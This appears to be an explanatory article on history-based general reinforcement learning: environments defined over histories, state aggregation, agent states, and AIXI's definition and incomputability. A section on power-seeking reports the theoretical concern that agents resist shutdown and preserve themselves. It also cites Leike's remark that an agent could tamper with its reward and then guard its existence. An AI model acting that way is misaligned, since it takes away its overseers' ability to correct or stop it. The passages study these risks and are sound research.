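# History-based general reinforcement learning: agents and environments without a given state set

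## What does it mean to describe a world without listing its states?

General reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in environments whose behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most theory of reinforcement learning begins with a list of states, the situations that the world can be in, and describes how actions move the world from one state to another. General reinforcement learning begins only with the actions an agent can take and the observations it can receive. The environment is a function that takes the whole past interaction and the agent's next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation. Some researchers use this description to define ideal agents for unknown worlds, and AIXI is the best known of these agents. Others use it to define what it would mean for an agent never to stop learning. The description is also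 relevant to the AI safety question of whether agents with very different goals would tend to acquire power and resist shutdown, because the best-known theorems on that question start from a list of states.

### Rewards and states

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns new information and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, rather than the largest immediate reward. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, illustrates the difference with chess, where an agent rewarded only for winning plays very badly if it considers only the next reward.

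If an interaction never ends, its rewards may add up to infinity, and two courses of action that both have infinite totals cannot be compared. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of one percent, this horizon is 459 steps.

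The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, and the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the state intuitively as something that should summarise everything the agent needs to choose well. Leike notes that most games for the Atari 2600 console, a common test for learning programs, are MDPs if the last four screen images count as one observation. (A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.) The console has 128 bytes of memory, so a game has at most 256¹²⁸ states, an enormous but finite number that cannot grow during play.

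Outside such games the agent seldom sees everything that matters. Leike's example is a shopper in a supermarket, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, allows for this. The world still moves among states, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. To write down a POMDP, a designer must specify the set of hidden states, the starting state, the probabilities of moving between states and the probabilities of each observation in each state, which is more than an MDP requires.

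Proofs that an agent will learn usually need a further assumption. Many assume an ergodic MDP, in which the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. In Leike's comparison, an agent that loses an Atari game starts again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not get a second attempt.

Researchers had good reason to accept all this. Given a set of states, one can compute the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. This method, called dynamic programming, underlies efficient and well-understood algorithms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite these algorithms as an understandable motive for building the field on Markov models.

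### Interface, history, environment and policy

The history-based alternative takes only a few definitions, which Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out compactly. An interface is a pair of sets, the actions A and the observations O, with at least two actions so that there is something to choose. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and H is the set of all histories, including the empty one with which every interaction begins. An environment is a function

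e: H × A → Δ(O)

where Δ(O) stands for the set of probability distributions over observations. Give it a history and an action, and it returns the probability of each observation that might come next. A policy is the matching function on the agent's side, from H to Δ(A): given a history, it returns the probability of each action.

Abel and colleagues draw no real distinction between an agent and its policy. They define an agent only by its behaviour, so a lookup table and a neural network that make the same choices after every history are the same agent. Every MDP and POMDP is an environment in this sense, but an environment need not come with a set of states.

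Rewards can be included in the description in two ways. Abel and colleagues use a function that assigns a number to each pair of action and observation, and they leave open whether the function is inside or outside the agent. In the literature on AIXI, the environment produces percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward.

A policy and an environment jointly fix the probability of every history. One multiplies, step by step, the policy's probability for the action by the environment's probability for the observation. The value of a policy after a history h is its expected discounted reward from there on,

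V(h) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | h ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come. An optimal policy has the highest possible value after every history. Such a policy always exists, as Leike reports, if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum.

### Three pulls of a lever

An example is a machine with two levers. The left lever pays a coin with probability 0.9, or 0.1 if the player also pulled it on the previous turn. The right lever always pays a coin with probability 0.5. The actions are left and right, the observations are coin and nothing, a coin gives a reward of 1, and γ is ½ to keep the arithmetic simple.

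At first the history is empty. The agent pulls left, the environment function gives a coin probability 0.9, and a coin drops. The history is now (left, coin). The agent pulls left again, but because the history has changed, a coin now has probability 0.1, and nothing comes out. The history is now (left, coin, left, nothing). On its third turn the agent pulls right, which produces a coin with probability 0.5, and gets one. If the agent's policy is certain to pull left, left and right, this history has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and its discounted reward is 1 + 0 + ¼ = 1.25. On the fourth turn, pulling left will again produce a coin with probability 0.9.

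An agent that always pulls left has a value of 1.0 at the start, because it expects 0.9 from the first pull and 0.1 from each later one, and the weights on the later pulls sum to 1. An agent that alternates, starting with left, has a value of about 1.53, and no policy does better.

To alternate, the agent must know which lever it pulled last. It can't tell from its latest observation, since a coin may come from either lever. A designer who knew the rule could write an MDP with two states, "left was last" and "left was not last". Without knowing the rule, the designer could not tell which fact about the past to keep, such as the last pull, the last ten pulls, or the number of coins so far. A rule based on any of these facts is a function from a history and an action to probabilities, so the definition of an environment already covers it.

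### Why give up the list?

Often the designer cannot list the world's states. Hutter starts from the problem that, except in special cases, we know neither an agent's goal nor its environment in advance. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates agents of this kind, Aslanides asks what rational behaviour would be under minimal assumptions about the environment if computation were no obstacle. The interface is much easier for a designer to specify than the states. Someone building a robot knows which signals go to its motors and which data come from its cameras, even without knowing the building it will work in.

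A function on histories can also describe a world that changes over time. In an ordinary MDP the transition probabilities are fixed, but the length of a history gives the current time step, so a function on histories can make the environment respond differently at step 10 and at step 10,000. Abel and colleagues rely on this to include changing environments in their definition.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add that real situations do not recur. For example, a reader of their paper can never return to the state of not having read it. They do not think a POMDP would solve this problem, because they object to the assumptions that usually accompany both MDPs and POMDPs, especially that the agent can restart or return to earlier states. If nothing recurs, researchers cannot estimate an expected sum of rewards by averaging over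 repeated trials, which is how they often evaluate a learning program.

Describing a world by histories rather than states makes learning harder. An agent in a small MDP can learn from returning to the same state many times, but a complete history never repeats within one lifetime. Ring (2005) opens *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* by warning that a task without structure leaves nothing to learn. Some other assumption of regularity is therefore needed. AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments before any evidence has come in. Bowling and Elelimy instead assume nothing beforehand and judge the agent in hindsight, by whether some systematic change to its behaviour would have served it better in the situations it met.

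### From Ring and Hutter to current use

The formalism developed from two lines of work. The first began with Ring's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), which describes continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". His program CHILD learned non-Markovian tasks, in which the current observation is not enough to choose well, and then applied its skills to harder ones. In 2005 Ring gave the idea a mathematical form. He argued that an agent that has learned the value of each state is poorly prepared when rewards move, because a small change in their position can greatly alter those values. He proposed moving away from the MDP and describing the environment by a probability distribution over possible futures for each history and policy.

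Hutter came to histories from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff had shown how to predict an unknown sequence generated by a computable process, and Hutter wanted to extend this to an agent whose actions influence what comes next. He modeled the agent and environment as two computing machines that write to each other on shared tapes, each with a working tape that the other cannot read. The environment's next message may depend on the whole exchange up to that point. He developed AIXI from this model. Leike's thesis and the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, belong to the same line of work.

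Abel and colleagues combined the two lines of research. They share Ring's interest in learning that never ends, and they say their emphasis on history instead of environment states comes directly from general reinforcement learning.

Recent work uses much the same definitions for different purposes. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for agents that improve themselves, the reward is a function of the history and the action, so a plain-language instruction in an observation can set the goal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the definitions to several agents, each with its own history, that learn of one another's actions only through their percepts. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues start from the definition of Abel and colleagues and add practical conditions. They consider an agent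 with one uninterrupted lifetime and no resets, for which nobody can list the relevant knowledge or future objectives in advance.

### Power-seeking and self-preservation

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for most final goals. An agent built to cure a disease and an agent built to win at chess have very different goals, but more computing power would help both, and both fail if someone switches them off too early. Power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps the agent running. Even an agent without a survival instinct can be expected to preserve itself, because it can't pursue its goal once it has stopped running.

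Leike writes that an agent able to modify its own reward mechanism would set the reward to its maximum and from then on try only to protect its own existence. He makes this remark informally, without proof, in a list of problems that game-playing programs leave unsolved.

To state a theorem about power-seeking, one has to define "most goals" and the ability to bring about many outcomes. A list of states makes both easy to define. A goal is a reward for each state, so one can ask for what share of all such reward functions a given action is best. Power is how well the agent could do, under many different goals, from its current state. The best-known theorems on power-seeking take this form, for MDPs with finitely many states.

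Without a list of states, each of these notions needs a new definition. Two courses of action that would have led to the same state now produce different histories. The range of possible goals is far wider, because a goal may reward one particular sequence of observations, or even a sequence of actions for its own sake. Shutdown must also be described differently. In an MDP it can be a state that the agent enters and never leaves, but a history contains only the agent's actions and observations.

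The difference matters because people now train and use agents in many settings that do not resemble a small MDP. Environments that involve language, memory or software tools often violate the Markov assumption, according to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of how such environments have developed. Anyone who applies a theorem about a fixed set of states there must also argue that a suitable set of states exists and that the theorem covers the agent's goals.

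## Is a history just a state by another name?

A sceptic may object that general reinforcement learning still uses states. An MDP requires only that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next. Every environment meets this requirement if the whole history counts as the state, because such a state omits nothing about the past. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) acknowledges this in passing. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) makes it part of its framework and describes the history-based setup as an MDP with infinitely many states, none of which ever repeats.

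Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, write out the construction in which every history is a state. From a history h, an action a leads to hao (h followed by a and an observation o) with the probability that the environment gives to o, and to any history not of this form with probability zero. On the two-lever machine, where a second left pull in a row pays with probability 0.1, pulling left after (left, coin) leads to (left, coin, left, coin) with probability 0.1 and to (left, coin, left, nothing) with probability 0.9.

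The objection is therefore correct. How much it matters depends on which theorems about MDPs are still useful when the states are histories.

### An MDP that never returns to a state

Some of the theory carries over, including the equation on which dynamic programming relies:

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₒ e(o | h, a) · [ r + γV*(hao) ]

Here V*(h) is the highest value any policy can have after h, e(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o, and r is the reward that comes with it. Dong and colleagues point out that equations of this kind have exactly one bounded solution, but finding it is harder with histories than with a finite set of states. An MDP with ten states gives ten equations in ten unknowns. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to histories one step longer than the left-hand side, so every equation brings in new unknowns, which need equations of their own, without end.

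The histories form a tree rooted at the empty history. With two actions and two observations, each history has four successors, so there are 4²⁰ histories of length 20, about 10¹². An agent that takes 20 steps passes through exactly one of these and can never return to it, whereas the two states of the lever machine occur repeatedly.

Learning suffers most, because an agent can no longer estimate a probability by counting what followed the same state and action. Majeed lists other conveniences of MDPs that may also disappear, such as reusing old plans. Theorems that assume an ergodic MDP don't apply either, since the agent can't return to any history, even in an Atari game that restarts after every loss. A guarantee that weakens as the number of states grows is useless when that number is infinite. One response is to judge the agent in hindsight, as Bowling and Elelimy do. A more common one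 is to look for a smaller set of states.

### A lamp and two buttons

Some environments cannot be described with a finite set of states. One example is a box with two buttons, left and right, and a lamp. After each press, the lamp is lit if the player has pressed both buttons equally often so far, and dark otherwise.

Suppose a designer tries to describe this box with k states. Consider the k + 1 histories in which the player has pressed only the left button, from zero to k times. At least two of these histories must share a state, say the ones with three and five presses. The box would then have to behave the same way after both. But pressing the right button three times lights the lamp after three left presses and leaves it dark after five.

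Hidden states, as in a POMDP, do not help. The lamp's response to any sequence of presses is certain, so predicting it would only require knowing which hidden states are currently possible. With k hidden states, there are at most 2ᵏ such sets, which is still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

The box can be described by the number of left presses minus the number of right presses, which has infinitely many possible values. Call this number the lead. After 20 presses, the lead has one of 21 values, while the player could have produced about a million different histories. The lead can also return to an earlier value, which a history never does. So a useful set of states may be much smaller than the tree of histories, even when no finite set is enough.

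### Learning which facts to keep

Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter introduced in 2009, tries to find a small set of states automatically. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, review its first five years. The learner searches for a function φ that maps every history to one of a small number of states, and then applies ordinary methods for MDPs to those states. It compares candidate maps by a cost:

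Cost(φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

CL stands for code length, the number of bits needed to write something down efficiently. The first term is the code length of the states the agent passed through, given its actions. The second is the code length of the rewards, given the states and actions. The third, the code length of the map itself, is usually small enough to ignore. A map with too many states makes the first term large and slows learning, because the agent has little experience of each state. A map with too few states hides regularities in the rewards, which then take more bits to record.

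The lever machine shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent pulls the levers at random. If φ sends every history to a single state, the left lever seems to give a reward half the time, and each result takes one bit to record. If φ tracks which lever was pulled last, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the state, and an efficient code needs only about 0.47 bits per result. Recording the extra state adds few bits, because the actions already determine it. A map that kept the last ten pulls would predict no better and would give the agent 1,024 states to learn about.

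In practice, the candidate maps are often suffix trees, which group histories by their most recent observations and can use more observations for some histories than for others. A search program splits and merges branches and keeps changes that lower the cost, though it sometimes accepts a worse map to avoid getting stuck. No finite suffix tree can track the lead in the lamp box.

This cost function may favor maps that predict things irrelevant to what the agent should do. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) therefore scored each map by how badly the agent predicted its future reward when using it, plus a penalty for the number of states. They tested this on Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. Their program did about as well as MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, with less than half the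 processor time and 36 times less memory. The 2014 review described the field's successes as mostly on toy problems.

The review describes another way to build a state, the predictive state representation, which lists the probabilities of various sequences of future observations, given the history so far. The difficulty is finding a small set of sequences whose probabilities determine those of all the others.

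### How much can an agent merge?

Early work on feature reinforcement learning looked for maps whose states form an MDP, at least approximately. Hutter showed in 2014 that this is more than an agent needs. Let Q*(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Suppose that whenever φ merges two histories, their values Q* differ by at most ε for every action. The agent can then pretend that the merged states form an MDP, solve it, and follow the solution. Its value will fall short of the best possible by at most

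2ε / (1 − γ)²

whether or not the merged states really have the Markov property. To get the transition probabilities of the pretended MDP, one averages the true ones over the histories in each state, and any weights will do.

The values in the pretended MDP differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the action that looks best there can be worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the bound.

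Suppose the agent earns 1 each time the lamp in the lamp box lights, with γ = ½. The best policy is to bring the lead back to zero, then keep moving one press away and returning. From the start this is worth about 0.67. When the lead is nine or more in either direction, the lamp is at least nine presses from lighting, so no action is worth more than about 0.005. A map can therefore send all such histories to one state and keep a separate state for each lead from −8 to 8, which makes 18 states. Hutter's bound then limits the loss to about 0.04. In the merged state, the agent presses the same button whichever side is ahead, so from some histories it would move away from balance for ever, but the reward it would miss is worth almost nothing. Eighteen states are enough to act almost optimally in the box, even though they cannot describe it. An agent that gives more weight to later rewards, with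 γ closer to 1, would need more states.

Merging histories can lead an agent to choose the wrong action, even when the same action is best after all of them. In an example from Hutter, an agent that cares only about its next reward can be in a poor situation or a rich one. In the poor situation, action α earns 1/6 and action β earns nothing. In the rich one, α earns 1 and β earns 1/2. So α is better in both. But α always leads to the poor situation, while β leads to either with equal probability. An agent that merges the two and goes by long-run averages finds that α earns 1/6 and β earns 1/4, so it chooses β. This can't happen if the merged histories also have exactly the same optimal value. Hutter left open how much an agent could lose when the values are only approximately the same.

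*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes (2018)* extends the approach to merging state-action pairs. In the lamp box, being three left presses ahead mirrors being three right presses ahead, with the buttons' roles swapped. Q* for each button differs between the two situations, so Hutter's condition does not allow merging them. If the agent may treat "the button that is behind" as one action, it can merge them, reducing the number of states from 18 to ten.

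Hutter also proved that some suitable map exists for every environment. If φ rounds the values Q* to a grid and merges the histories that round to the same numbers, the number of states has a limit that does not depend on the environment at all. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the limit as

( 2 / (ε(1 − γ)³) )^|A|

for rewards between 0 and 1, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is now the loss the agent will accept. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 400 million states.

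Hutter acknowledges that this map depends on Q*, and that anyone who knew Q* would already know how to act. The theorem is useful mainly to a program that searches through many maps, because the program doesn't have to check whether the states of a promising map form an MDP. Since Q* depends on the reward, a set of states built for one goal may be useless for another. This matters for power-seeking theorems that compare many goals on one set of states.

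### States in the agent and states in the world

An agent on a real computer cannot store and reread an ever-growing history. Dong and colleagues instead let it keep an agent state, which it updates at each step using the previous agent state and the latest action and observation. One part, the aleatoric state, summarises the agent's current situation. Another holds what the agent has learned about the environment, and a third holds data such as a clock reading. The agent uses the aleatoric state and what it has learned to choose its actions. The aleatoric state need not have the Markov property.

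Their example is a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes at each step with probability one half, while fast service takes one step and costs $0.50. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, because slow service damages the station's reputation. An agent would have to remember all twelve service times to predict arrivals properly, but this agent's aleatoric state is a single bit that records whether a customer is present.

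In simulations, the agent still learned that serving faster brought in more customers, and its profits rose. Two simpler agents never left the slow mode. One estimated the arrival rate and assumed it would stay the same, and the other also tested the effect of serving slightly faster. A single bit is enough here because the best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns $0.50 per step and requires no memory of the station's reputation.

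Dong and colleagues measure what an aleatoric state leaves out by its distortion, the largest difference in Q* between two histories that lead to the same aleatoric state, for the same action and over all sufficiently long planning horizons. They prove that their agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. In some environments, no policy based on the aleatoric state alone can get the shortfall below the distortion, so there is limited room for improvement. The time the agent needs grows with the number of aleatoric states but does not depend on the number of states in the environment.

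For agents that look far ahead, this improves on the earlier bound. Converted to a loss per step, Hutter's bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, whereas the factor of four stays the same. But the result holds only if the best policy based on the aleatoric state has the same long-run average reward after every history, however bad. That condition generally fails in environments where a mistake can be permanent, so the claim that the agent can operate in any environment is weaker than it sounds.

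In an MDP or POMDP, the state of the world is part of a hypothesis about how the environment works, whereas an agent state is a summary of what the agent has done and seen. A designer or a learning program chooses this summary for a purpose. A poor choice makes the agent perform badly, but it is not a false claim about the world.

A history is a record of this second kind, except that it leaves nothing out. If each history is treated as a state of the world, pressing left and then right leads to a different state from pressing right and then left, even though the lamp box ends up in the same condition. This is a problem for proofs about power-seeking that rely on different routes leading to the same state. A history also doesn't show what is inside the box. Two boxes with different mechanisms may respond identically to every sequence of presses, and in the history-based formalism they are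 then the same environment.

### What the interface still fixes

The formalism requires a list of actions and a list of observations, but not a list of states. Everything that can happen to the agent is a sequence of these actions and observations.

Such sequences can represent many new things. Dong and colleagues mention an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal, with keystrokes and mouse movements as actions and the pixels of the screen as observations. If someone builds a new website after the agent has started, the agent sees it as a new arrangement of familiar pixels. A robot that receives a gripper or an infrared camera after it has started is a harder case, because its new actions or observations were not on the original lists.

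Majeed defines the action set as the union of all the action sets the agent will ever have. Actions that are not yet available do nothing or bring a penalty. He compares them to a chess player's foot movements, which normally have no effect on the game. The agent doesn't need to know which actions are available at a given time, but whoever writes the model must know in advance every action that will ever be added. The union could also become infinite if new kinds of action kept arriving forever, but Majeed assumes a finite set to keep the mathematics simple.

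Another possible answer is to write everything in binary, since two symbols can encode any number of actions. Majeed and Hutter did this for actions, although their aim was to reduce the number of states. They give each action a d-bit code, which the agent chooses one bit at a time. Until the code is complete, the agent receives the last observation again and a reward of zero. A decoder then passes the action to the real environment. To compensate for the extra steps, the discount factor per bit becomes γ^(1/d), so with four-bit codes 0.9 becomes about 0.974. A nearly optimal policy for the binary version remains nearly optimal when the decoder translates it back.

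The binary version needs far fewer states. In the limit given above, the number of actions is an exponent, and in the binary version that exponent is always two. For 16 actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as before, the limit drops from about 7 × 10⁶⁸ states to fewer than 10¹³. However, the agent must plan across four times as many steps.

The decoder in this construction covers only the original actions, so somebody has to write a new decoder when the robot gets its gripper. Five actions need three bits, which leaves three spare codes, but Majeed and Hutter use these as duplicates of an existing action.

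One can avoid this problem by treating the decoder as part of the environment. The agent then only sends bits, and their effect depends on the history. The code 101 might do nothing until an engineer attaches the gripper, and close the gripper from then on. This works mathematically. The new action is one more case of an environment that changes over time, and nobody has to list the robot's future equipment in advance. The agent's problem is harder, though, because it must discover that a code that never had an effect now has one. The same approach works for new sensors, whose readings arrive as strings of bits.

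Binary coding therefore removes the limit on the number of symbols, but the channel that carries them is still limited. In Majeed and Hutter's construction, the environment waits while the agent spells out its action, but a robot that is falling over has no such pause. A new camera may also produce data faster than the old channel can carry them, so that some arrive late or not at all. The channel must also be the only way the agent and environment affect each other, a setup Majeed calls dualistic. An engineer can route a new sensor through the channel, but changing the agent's program directly bypasses it.

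## How does AIXI act when it is given no model of the world?

AIXI starts with a list of candidate environments that covers every environment a computer program can simulate, so it doesn't need to be told which one is true. Each candidate has a weight and is a complete rule for the probabilities of the next percept (an observation together with a reward). AIXI predicts with the weighted average of all the candidates and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that average. It learns by shifting weight towards the candidates that have predicted well. Counting what followed the same history before wouldn't work, because a complete history never repeats.

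### An agent that knows its environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from a much simpler agent, AIμ, which knows the true environment μ. AIμ follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter adds up the rewards without discounting and keeps the total finite by limiting the agent's lifetime to m steps.

The agent can then plan backwards from the last step. For every history that might precede that step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves back one step and compares the actions there, counting both the immediate reward and the expected reward from the best last action. It repeats this until it reaches the present. This calculation is called expectimax because it alternates between an expectation over percepts and a maximum over actions.

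Hutter sees nothing remarkable in AIμ, because once the environment μ is known, the only difficulty is the amount of computation. An agent that doesn't know μ needs a substitute for it to plan with.

### Averaging over a class of environments

The next agent, AIξ, has a list M of candidate environments. It gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν), a positive number that expresses how plausible ν is before any evidence, and the weights add up to one. Write a₁…aₜ for the actions so far and x₁…xₜ for the percepts. The mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi) is

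ξ(x₁…xₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₜ | a₁…aₜ)

where the sum runs over all ν in M. The last factor is the probability that ν produces these percepts if the agent takes these actions. After a history h, made up of these actions and percepts, the weight of ν becomes

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₜ | a₁…aₜ) / ξ(x₁…xₜ | a₁…aₜ)

This is Bayes' rule. A candidate's weight doubles if the candidate assigned the actual percepts twice the probability that the mixture did, and falls permanently to zero if it assigned them probability zero.

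*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) proves that the mixture ξ is itself an environment, meaning that it gives probabilities for the next percept after any history and action. The agent can therefore plan in ξ exactly as AIμ plans in μ, and AIξ is the optimal policy for ξ. Its plans account for how the weights will change after each percept it might receive.

### A safe action and a risky one

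Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives either 1 or 0. The risky action gives 1 with probability 0.8 in a good environment and 0.2 in a bad one. The agent assigns each environment a weight of one half and acts for two steps.

Under the mixture, the risky action pays with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would be indifferent. With two steps, the first result can guide the second choice. If the risky action pays, the weight of the good environment rises to 0.8. The chance of a second payment is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the agent repeats the action. If it pays nothing, the weight of the good environment falls to 0.2 and the chance of a payment to 0.32, so the agent switches to the safe action. Trying the risky action first is therefore worth

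0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.09

Starting with the safe action reveals nothing about the environment and is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00. The agent takes the risk.

Many learning programs explore by taking a random action now and then, or by adding a bonus for novelty to the reward. AIξ needs no such rule, because it values information by exactly the reward that information is expected to bring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an agent also stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. It may not even start. If the safe action gave a reward above 0.56, trying the risky action would be expected to lose more reward over two steps than the information would gain, so the agent would never try it, even in the good environment.

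The expected totals show what the agent gains and loses by exploring:

| Policy | Good environment | Bad environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risky first, then adapt (AIξ) | 1.54 | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Knows the environment (AIμ) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

In the bad environment, AIξ does worse than an agent that never explores. AIξ is the best policy on average under its own weights, and AIXI is optimal in the same sense.

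### From a short list to every program

AIXI is AIξ with the largest list that still allows a program to approximate the mixture. The list contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a technical class that includes every computable environment. The weight of each candidate is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. The lamp box requires only a program that keeps a single count. AIXI therefore gives it a substantial weight, although no finite set of states can describe it.

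The action that AIXI takes at step t is

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The expression is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the total reward of a possible future by the probability that the mixture gives to the past and that future together. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and each max picks the best action at that step, given everything before it. The "arg max" at the front picks the present action with the highest value. The formula has no separate step for learning, but candidates that predicted the past badly have little influence on the choice because they give the whole sequence a low probability.

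AIXI's predictions improve quickly if the true environment μ is computable. Veness and colleagues report a limit on the squared differences between the probabilities that μ and the mixture ξ give to the next percept. For any sequence of actions, the expected sum of these squared differences over all steps is at most K(μ) ln 2. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, this sum is at most 693, however long the interaction lasts, so the predictions are off by more than 0.1 on an average of at most about 69,000 steps. The limit holds because ξ always gives the percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives them. It only covers the consequences of actions that the agent actually takes.

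The length of the shortest program depends on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor. With a 100-bit interpreter, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Genewein and colleagues write that researchers often regard the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. Some choices prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The choice of machine is therefore an assumption about which worlds are likely, even though AIXI needs no model of its own world.

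The same construction works for goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. The paper requires this function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference to its value. Without that condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent that doesn't discount receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but whichever step it chooses, it would receive more by waiting one step longer.

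### Why the probabilities may fall short of one

Ordinary probabilities of the next percept add up to one, but in a semimeasure they may add up to less. AIXI's list of candidate environments has to include semimeasures because a program may run forever without producing the next percept.

A program might assign a total probability of 0.9 to the outcomes of a coin toss and then run forever without assigning the remaining 0.1. Someone watching it could never be sure that it wouldn't assign the rest later. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, so the defective ones can't be filtered out and the list includes them too.

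This is also why the class is lower semicomputable rather than computable. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, without indicating how close they are. For instance, the probability that the program above has assigned so far can only go up as it runs. If the probabilities were sure to add up to one, rising estimates for "nothing" would also give a falling upper bound on "coin", and one could compute both to any accuracy. This method fails when some probability may be missing.

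One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, which some researchers equate with the agent's death. One can also treat it as a defect of the predictor and divide it among the possible percepts, as a rescaling proposed by Solomonoff does. In AIXI's usual value function, the missing probability contributes no further reward.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Leike proves that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the weights. He assumes that some program computes AIXI's action after every history, and derives a contradiction.

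An environment could run such a program to predict AIXI's actions. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. Since this environment is computable, it is on AIXI's list with some positive weight w.

When AIXI acts in this environment, it always acts as predicted, so it never receives a reward and learns to expect none. Eventually, the value it expects falls below w (on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has value 1). But this environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and in this environment a deviation brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The expected value of deviating is therefore at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from the action it takes. AIXI would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program correctly computes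 its actions, so no such program can exist.

AIXI can be approximated, but only in a weak sense. Leike shows that for any ε above zero, some policy whose value is within ε of AIXI's is limit computable. This means that a program can keep revising its choice of action and will eventually settle on the policy's action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Choosing exactly AIXI's action is harder because of ties. A program can usually find out eventually that one action is better than another, but no finite calculation can confirm that two values are exactly equal.

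A policy that accepts a small loss compared with AIXI isn't always computable either. Leike constructs a universal machine for which any policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value would solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no program can do. The difficulty comes from the size of the list of possible environments rather than from planning, because a nearly optimal policy is computable if the agent knows its environment and that environment is computable and has no missing probability.

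Hutter responded with a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It picks the program for which it can prove the highest value. Hutter shows that this agent is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But its computing time per action is on the order of t · 2ˡ. Even for programs of 100 bits, which are far too short for most purposes, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

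### The Monte Carlo approximation

In 2011 Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI, the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixture over all programs and the complete search through possible futures, the two parts of AIXI that are infeasible to compute.

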